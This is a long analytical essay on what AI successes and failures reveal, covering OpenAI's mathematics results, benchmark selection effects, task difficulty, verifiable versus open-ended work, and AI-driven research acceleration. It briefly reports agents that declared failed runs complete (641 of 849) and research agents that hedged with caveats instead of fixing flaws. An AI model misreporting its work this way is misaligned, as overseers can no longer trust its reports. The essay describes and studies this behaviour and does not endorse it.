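The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Even if each withdrawal removed a whole problem from the 372, the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

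The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained on the day after the release that "We know nothing about the failure rate" (Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). That goes too far, because the figure of 4,000 gives us a rough rate, but it doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed on. Someone with an open problem to solve would want to know whether a rate of 9% means that the model has about a 9% chance on every problem, or that it reliably solves one problem in eleven and never solves the others.

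One clue suggests that the rate varied a good deal. By Leech and colleagues' count, the results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model got a result on 18% of them and on only 8% of the rest. If some were not, the gap is even wider. The most important problems are not necessarily the hardest, and OpenAI may have put more effort into the famous ones. It certainly did for the Riemann result, which did not come from its standard procedure.

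The same source gives a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lists of problems may have been very different, so the drop from 45% to 9% doesn't mean that the model got worse.

### Why a checked proof survives selection

In medicine, unreported failures can undermine the reported successes. If a company tests 20 useless drugs and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, it will probably find at least one that seems to work. Anyone who hears only about that drug will be misled. However, a correct proof by an AI model stays correct no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve.

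This holds only if the proof is correct. Suppose a model finds a correct proof for 9% of the problems it tries and writes a faulty but convincing proof for another 3%. A quarter of its apparent successes are then wrong. Independent checking of the successes becomes more important as a company tries more problems and as the model can solve fewer of them.

Many of OpenAI's results have had such a check. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers came with any Lean code.

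A reader still has to check that the code states the right theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, the Xena post notes that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. So the code makes some of the 372 results certain, but people have to check the others. One certain result on a very hard problem shows that the model can solve such problems, but finding its exact success rate requires someone to check all 372 results.

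### Hard problems and neglected ones

A problem may be listed as open because experts have tried it and failed, because hardly anyone has tried it, or because whoever listed it didn't know it had been solved. In October 2025, the OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than one thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which is useful but is a different ability from solving open problems, and Weil deleted the post.

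In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that they had systematically run the company's Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. They settled 13. For eight of these, the model had found an already published solution, and only five problems, or 0.7% of those tried, had solutions that seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has followed such attempts closely, put the success rate at one or two percent at about that time and observed that the problems AI solved first were mostly among the easier ones.

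Smaller trials by individuals can be informative if they report every attempt. Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems, adding at most a generic prompt, and got "a few results I consider nontrivial". If "a few" means three to five, the success rate was 6% to 10%, similar to OpenAI's a year later. But the two lists contained very different problems, so the similar rates don't mean that AI hadn't improved.

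A success is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts came before it. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a report about Neel Somani, a software engineer who pasted an open problem into ChatGPT and came back 15 minutes later to a complete and correct solution. The 15 minutes could mean that the model was very good, or that the problem was fairly easy and nobody had tried it. If difficulty means how often people fail, a problem that no one has attempted has no measured difficulty.

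Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, asked how significant the problems behind the early Erdős results were and how hard people had tried to solve them. We can answer both questions for some of the October results. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) lists several that are important in theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can give even slightly better approximate answers than today's methods do. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Another result shows that programs with very little memory gain nothing from using randomness, which a community of researchers had been trying to prove. A third broke a speed barrier for multiplying large numbers that had stood since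 the 1960s.

Neglect of these problems can't explain the model's results. One of the problems was a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the model's answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

### Choosing the problems before the attempt

If someone fixes the list of problems in advance, a company can't leave out the ones its model fails on. Two mathematics projects do this in different ways.

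In First Proof, mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have answered but not yet published. The model can't look up the answers, and experts can compare its proof with one they know is correct. The second batch, released in June 2026, had ten questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven right. The doubt about the seventh hardly matters, because ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With six correct answers out of ten, the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

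That is still far above 9%, even though the model that OpenAI used in October was probably stronger. The likely reason is that a mathematician had already found a proof for every First Proof question. By contrast, some open problems may need theories that don't exist yet, and others may have no proof either way. First Proof therefore measures how well AI does research that people can already do, which is reasonable to measure but doesn't show whether AI can solve problems that people can't.

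Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of problems that nobody has solved, unlike the graded tiers of the original FrontierMath, whose answers the problem writers knew. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the collection can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because each problem stays on the list and counts as a failure until a model solves it. Mathematicians also judge how significant each problem is, so a solution to a minor one doesn't count the same as a breakthrough.

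The collection has its own selection effect, because a program has to be able to check each solution. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham described the requirements as "admittedly somewhat unnatural", since a problem has to be unsolved and interesting, and its solution has to happen to be verifiable. Like the original FrontierMath, the collection leaves out most proofs and favours problems that ask for an object a program can test. A success rate on these problems would therefore not apply to mathematics as a whole.

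Even with a fixed list, someone has to decide what counts as a success by AI. Epoch AI originally credited AI only if it had worked completely alone, and otherwise marked the problem as solved by humans. It changed this rule in September 2026, after people had solved several problems by directing AI step by step. It now labels such solutions "human + AI", because it thought these people would probably not have succeeded without AI. The old rule would have understated AI's contribution to these solutions, while crediting them to AI alone would have overstated it.

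So far, only OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs. A company with access can test many candidate answers in private before announcing one that passes. The public list then shows how many problems AI has solved, but not how many attempts each took.

### How much effort went into each success

Effort can change a success rate as much as the choice of problems can. OpenAI's most expensive success was its solution, in September 2026, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. It asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, a total of up to 880,000 hours of work, at a cost of millions of dollars.

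The October results were far cheaper. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI must therefore have spent thousands of times as much on Navier–Stokes as on a typical problem in October. The Navier–Stokes result shows what a company can achieve if it spends almost without limit, while the October results are closer to what a mathematician with a subscription might soon be able to do.

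A simple calculation shows how effort can hide a low success rate. Suppose that a single agent has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem. If 10,000 agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Journalists would correctly report that AI had solved the problem, even though almost every agent failed. Such a search works best where successes are easy to recognise, as when a computer can check the proofs. Otherwise, the one correct answer would be hard to find among the other 9,999. The calculation doesn't describe the Navier–Stokes project itself, where the agents worked together and could build on each other's ideas. It also assumes that every agent has some chance of success, since more attempts won't help if a problem is completely beyond the model.

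Figures for effort usually leave out the failures. OpenAI's three hours is an average for only the problems where the model got a result. If the model spent as long on each of the others, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. On Leech and colleagues' estimate, each result would then cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's salary for a year's work on a problem. The real figure could be quite different if the failed attempts were shorter or much longer.

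The cost of the ten August results is even less clear. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each. But OpenAI's statement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which could also mean all ten together. Either way, the figure covers only problems that the model solved. If the rumour of 500 attempts were true and each had cost $2,000, OpenAI would have spent a million dollars, or $100,000 per result.

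Comparisons with human effort need similar care. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to put one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a computer can check. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, Cook estimates 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, nearly 8,000 times faster. But this compares elapsed time with total working time. If 1,000 agents shared the job, they worked up to 17,000 hours in total, and the saving in working time could be as little as eightfold. The speed matters to anyone waiting for the result, but it is a poor measure of each agent's efficiency.

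### Easy tasks are not the whole explanation

An AI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a counterexample to the claim that AI succeeds only on easy tasks. The same model got nowhere on thousands of other problems, but one success on a hard task is enough to refute that claim, however carefully a company selected the success from its failures.

It is still fair to make the milder complaint that the successes people hear about make AI seem more reliable on hard tasks than it is. This is clearly true for the problems that OpenAI tried in October, since the model got no result on about 91% of them. That matters a great deal to someone who needs the answer to one particular problem, but little to someone who would be happy with a solution to any of the 4,000. The 91% also comes from one model, mostly working from a single prompt, on one company's list of mathematical problems, so an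 engineer or a lawyer can't use it to estimate how often AI would succeed at the hardest parts of their work.

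## What success or failure on some tasks says about others, now and later

An AI model that can prove an important theorem may still be unable to check an invoice. If tasks had a single order of difficulty, the same for people and machines, success on one task would imply success on every easier task, and failure would imply failure on every harder one. We reason about people this way, and it mostly works. Someone who has passed a calculus exam can nearly always add fractions.

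### Whether difficulty is one ladder

In 2024, before they developed their rating scales for task demands, Zhou and colleagues published evidence in *Nature* against ranking all tasks in a single order of difficulty. They tested models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM) on additions, anagrams, science questions and other short problems, and graded each problem by how hard people would expect it to be. Larger models did better overall, but even the best made mistakes on problems that people find easy. Larger models were also more likely to give a wrong answer where smaller ones had avoided the question, which made their mistakes harder to notice.

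The best model in that study was GPT-4, which is long out of date, but in newer tests too, the tasks that are hard for people only partly match those that are hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and only 18% of those they got wrong all three times. But OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong all three times. Some of those 43 were probably only moderately hard for people, because if half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people chosen at random will all fail about one time in eight.

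Models also miss things that most people find. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of human solvers found the word "loll" and 84% found "illicit", while models missed each of them 98% of the time. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which may be why they have trouble with doubled consonants. Different models agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.46) more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different units. *RELIC* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a string of symbols fits the grammar of an invented language, and most of the models found the same examples hard. Models therefore seem to share an order of difficulty that partly matches the human one.

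The overlap between what people and models find hard may grow as models improve. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence by how often people and models misunderstood them, and larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one. Most of the remaining disagreement came from garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which were unusually hard for models. Seven is a small sample, though, and other work finds no overlap. According to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined results on the grading of short answers by AI, disagreement among human graders doesn't predict where models will grade badly. Human graders disagree when an answer or the marking guide is ambiguous, whereas models can make mistakes just because of children's spelling.

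Even tasks that look almost the same can give different results. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. In one of her examples, Apple researchers took a sum about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Models did much worse on problems altered in this way. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the same weakness in models taking a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant detail lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. Accuracy fell most on problems that the models rated as easy, perhaps partly because it can't fall on problems that a model never solves.

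A model that succeeds on one task is more likely to succeed on a close variant, so Mitchell's claim is too strong if it means that one success tells us nothing about similar tasks. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten near-identical versions of the same instructions. On one type of instruction, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% when it had to get all ten versions right. If its failures had been independent, the score would have fallen to 66% (0.96 to the tenth power). Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, fell from 83% to 40%, where independent failures would have given 16%. We therefore need to try several variants before relying on a weaker model.

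### Why ten-minute tasks can resist automation

In the 2025 essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why AI could do hour-long software tasks but hadn't taken over nearly everything that takes ten minutes. People may still do some tasks simply because nobody realises that AI can do them. In a challenge the essay mentions, people forecast whether GPT-4 would solve particular tasks, and the median participant did worse than if they had given every task a 50% chance.

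The essay gives more weight to three other reasons. One is that a time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. A similar analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but nobody would have concluded that they could do a day's office work. In spring 2025, when the best models had software horizons of about an hour, the best AI system completed 42.5% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, while people completed 73%, typically in under two minutes each. Another reason is reliability, since extrapolating METR's curve to 99% success shrinks the horizon from an hour to under a minute.

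The third reason is that real tasks depend on context. An email takes ten minutes to write, but the writer may need to remember last week's conversation, know the schedule and have a view on whether a job offer is attractive. A model without that context can write the sentences much faster than any person and still get the reply wrong.

The email takes an insider ten minutes to answer. A newcomer might need two hours to answer it properly, most of it spent finding out what had happened, just as contractors took much longer than maintainers to solve problems in METR's software. A model without access to the history is in the newcomer's position. Some of this context, such as a calendar, is easy to supply. Supplying the rest might mean recording people's conversations, which raises privacy problems that a better model can't solve. People can therefore keep doing a short task for years for reasons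 that reveal little about the limits of AI.

### Puzzles that grow until models fail

Failures on very long tasks are also easy to misread. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

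Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few discs, but their success fell to zero at around ten discs, which take 1,023 moves. Close to that size they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them a step-by-step method didn't help. The researchers took the collapse as a sign of a basic limit in how these models reason.

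A score can collapse without any sudden loss of ability, however. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one mistake spoils the solution, it will solve 88% of seven-disc towers, 36% of ten-disc towers and 0.03% of thirteen-disc towers. The score falls steeply as discs are added, even though the model is equally good at every move.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher who wrote a reply with help from Claude, made two objections. The first was that the models had to write out every move and would run out of room. This explains failures on the largest towers but not on smaller ones. If each move takes about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), the 64,000-token limit allows a solution for up to twelve discs, or eleven if the model writes the whole solution twice. The second was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across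 a river under certain rules, nobody can get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' failures to do so as errors. This second objection was correct, although the reply contained mistakes and Lawsen later said it had started as a joke.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in July 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removed the problem of length, still failed at about eight discs. But when given only solvable river crossings, the models could handle more than 100 pairs. *RELIC* gives separate evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. Its questions need only a yes or no, and accuracy still fell almost to the level of guessing as the grammars and strings got longer.

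In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was already somewhat old. Their system asked for one move at a time, sampled the model several times and accepted an answer when it led the others by enough votes. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model could have discovered it, but it does show that a system built from a weak model can carry out a plan a thousand times longer than the one on which stronger models had failed. The Apple results were good evidence about single models working through a puzzle in one go, but we can infer little from them about what people could build with such models.

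### Training on easy tasks

Companies need examples to train models, and examples of very hard tasks are expensive, often wrong and sometimes impossible for people to produce. It therefore matters whether training on easy tasks also improves performance on hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained open models on easy questions, such as science questions for eight-year-olds, and tested them on hard ones, up to college level. Their measure was

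share of the gain recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training).

If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions achieves 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. In most of the experiments, the figure was between 70% and 100%. Hard examples were sometimes worse for training than easy ones because more of them were labeled with wrong answers.

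The result depends on what we mean by easy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) notes Hase and colleagues' finding that several reasonable measures of difficulty barely correlate with each other, although each helps to predict how well a model does. Questions that count as easy because of the school year they are meant for may therefore include many that are hard for a model, so training on them may not be a strict test. In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues ran a stricter one in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranking questions by how thousands of language models had done on them rather than by human opinion. Training helped with questions of similar difficulty, but the benefit often faded as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easy or hard.

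*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* looked at a different kind of transfer. It trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt, then used only easy questions to train a simple detector to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. On harder questions, the detector still recovered 75% of the accuracy lost to the false answers. The models' internal activity already contained the right answer, and the detector only had to find it. Easy examples seem to be good at bringing out an ability that a model already has, but there is much less evidence that they can create one it lacks.

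### Moravec's observation

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that this was because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over a far shorter time. We find seeing easy because our brains do it so well. If he was right, how hard a task is for humans could be a misleading guide to how hard it is for machines, and in some areas the order might even be reversed.

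Arvind Narayanan has argued that nobody has properly tested this, and that it partly describes which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a list of names, or tasks that are hopeless for both.

To see how strong this effect could be, imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. A task that is easy for people then has an 80% chance of being easy for machines. But suppose researchers ignore the 400 tasks that are easy for both and 350 of the 400 that are hard for both. Of the 250 tasks they study, 100 are easy for people, and all of those are hard for machines. Two-thirds of the other 150, which are hard for people, are easy for machines. Someone who read only this research would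 take Moravec's observation for a general rule.

Benchmarks still have this bias. ARC-AGI's makers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so we can't use its puzzles to estimate how common such tasks are. But even if Narayanan is right, tasks such as making coffee are still hard for AI, and they make up a good part of the economy. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that people could do roughly 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely. Many of the others, such as cleaning a hotel room, need the kind of perception and movement that Moravec had in mind.

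### Tasks that are hard to check

The current version of this disagreement is about verifiable tasks, whose results people can check quickly and accurately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on these tasks, but see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended tasks. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks without improving slowly at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

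They agree that models are worse at open-ended work today. Kapoor and colleagues rely on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

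The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers found later, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the work was too poor for that to have decided the outcome.

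Agents may also be bad at recognising that they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that when ten models worked in Claude Code, 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. A program that checks the result catches such a failure at once, but if nobody can check the result quickly, a supervisor may not find out for weeks.

### Whether the gap is growing

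Two rejected papers from one summer can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. To show growth, we need results from at least two dates and a way to measure the gap. Suppose that the time horizon on verifiable tasks is 64 hours and doubles every four months, and that open-ended tasks follow the same path two years later. Two years is six doublings, so the horizon on open-ended tasks is one hour. A year later, the two horizons are 512 hours and 8 hours. The gap has grown from 63 hours to 504, which Kapoor and colleagues could fairly call a growing chasm, but open-ended tasks are still two years behind, so Todd could also fairly call it a constant delay.

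They disagree about the facts only if performance on open-ended tasks is improving at a slower proportional rate. If the one-hour horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach 2.8 hours after a year, and the delay would grow from two years to two and a half.

Todd gives many examples of progress. One benchmark compares how models and experts score arguments in philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark measures research taste by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given result with experiments it designs. Progress on that benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

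These examples make it hard to believe that AI has stopped improving at work that requires judgment. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody can score, because each of them had to be scored somehow. A program can measure one part of research taste, choosing experiments that save computing, but not another, deciding which question is worth a year's work. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that tests of such work rely on imperfect AI judges or on comparisons with existing human answers, so many people fall back on their daily experience of the models.

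Todd also cites sales figures. He says that AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books in 2026, and that these books earn about 10% of revenue. By those figures, they earn on average about 44% as much per book as the rest. That is a large increase from almost nothing in 2023, but people buying books with AI text in them doesn't show that AI can plan and write a good one.

METR's task of designing new evaluations provides one of the few direct comparisons over time. Within a year, the best model went from clearly below the staff's standard to borderline. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Todd can each find support in METR's result, since the best model improved but still fell short. With only two dates and a verbal rating, nobody can tell whether models improved faster or slower at this task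 than at coding.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has the best evidence for a widening gap. It compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of how well agents do the tasks that employees of OpenAI and Google give them. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons forecast from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

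Critics replied that some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible, which could greatly shorten the internal horizons. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of about −2 that METR's data imply for single models, tasks have to be about five times shorter for a model to succeed at 94% of them instead of 80%. That would reduce Naam's ratios to about 7 and 8. A constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain the slower growth, but researchers may have started to delegate harder work as the agents improved.

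Todd also gives a reason to expect the gap to close. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check, only more slowly. The slowdown can be large. A program that tests code in one minute can run half a million tests in a year, one after another, but if it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was any good, a year gives only two results. Companies can run many projects side by side and use early signs of success instead of waiting for the final result, but those signs can be wrong.

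Todd's other reason is that models carry over what they learn on verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. The experiments on easy training data give this some support, but mainly for tasks close to those the models were trained on. Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks if current trends continue for four more years, or much sooner if somebody discovers a more efficient way for models to learn.

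### Faster progress at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

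The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

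Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The finding is therefore consistent with either side of the dispute. Suppose that in October 2025 models were two years behind on open-ended tasks, and that in the following year they made two years' worth of progress on well-specified tasks. If progress on open-ended tasks continued at the old pace, the gap is now three years of progress at that pace. If progress on open-ended tasks also doubled, the gap is still two years at the old pace, but at the new pace models will reach today's level on well-specified tasks in one year.

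METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is more directly relevant to open-ended work, because improving a model involves a lot of it. If judgment takes up half of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with it, then even infinitely fast help with everything else can at most double what they get done.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labour must have sped up by much more than that. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, and the company can't run many more experiments, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.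 A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work AI can't help with used to take up less than a tenth of researchers' time.

If that estimate is right, AI must already help with some of the judgment in research. But the estimate depends on a simple economic model, and Cotra says that much higher or lower figures are plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but people badly misjudged such effects in METR's first experiment with programmers. A smaller speed-up would fit the results of Kirgis and colleagues, with agents doing the engineering and people deciding what to build. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check whether human judgment was among the bottlenecks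 METR considered.

### How much to change a forecast

A result should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one view of the future than under another. Only some of the kinds of evidence that people most often argue about meet this condition.

Suppose the makers of a new benchmark looked for tasks that models fail, and you thought there was a 70% chance that models would pass such a test within two years. A low initial score was almost certain whether or not models will pass by then, so your estimate should stay at 70%. The scores of the next few models are much more informative, because nobody chose the tasks to make those models fail. If these scores hardly move while scores on other benchmarks approach the maximum, and people have shown that the tasks are possible, your estimate should fall.

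Failure on ordinary work should lower your estimate of what AI can do now. Suppose you consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for a model doing the tasks in your office. If you try eleven tasks at random and it fails them all, your best estimate of its success rate falls from 50% to about 8% (1/13). The failures are much weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do next year. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, so a forecast based only on the launch score would have been badly wrong.

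Repeated failure by successive models on the same task is better evidence of a lasting obstacle than a single model's failure. Suppose you think it equally likely that the problem will persist or that each new model will have an even chance of solving it. If the next four models all fail, the chance that the problem will persist rises from 50% to 94%. It also helps to find out why the models failed. If they never saw a file they needed, for example, the forecast depends on when they will get access to it, and a better model may make no difference.

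A single success on a hard task shows that AI can do such a task, but it should barely change how often you expect AI to succeed. Suppose a company announces one solved problem and you don't know how many it tried. If it tried 100, a model that solves 5% of such problems would have solved at least one 99.4% of the time, and a model that solves 50% would have done so practically every time. The announcement therefore leaves the odds between the two almost unchanged. The success should raise your forecast most for problems of the same kind whose answers are easy to check, because there even a 5% success rate is useful to someone who can make twenty attempts. For an easier task of a different kind, such as processing invoices, it is better to test the AI on a few invoices.
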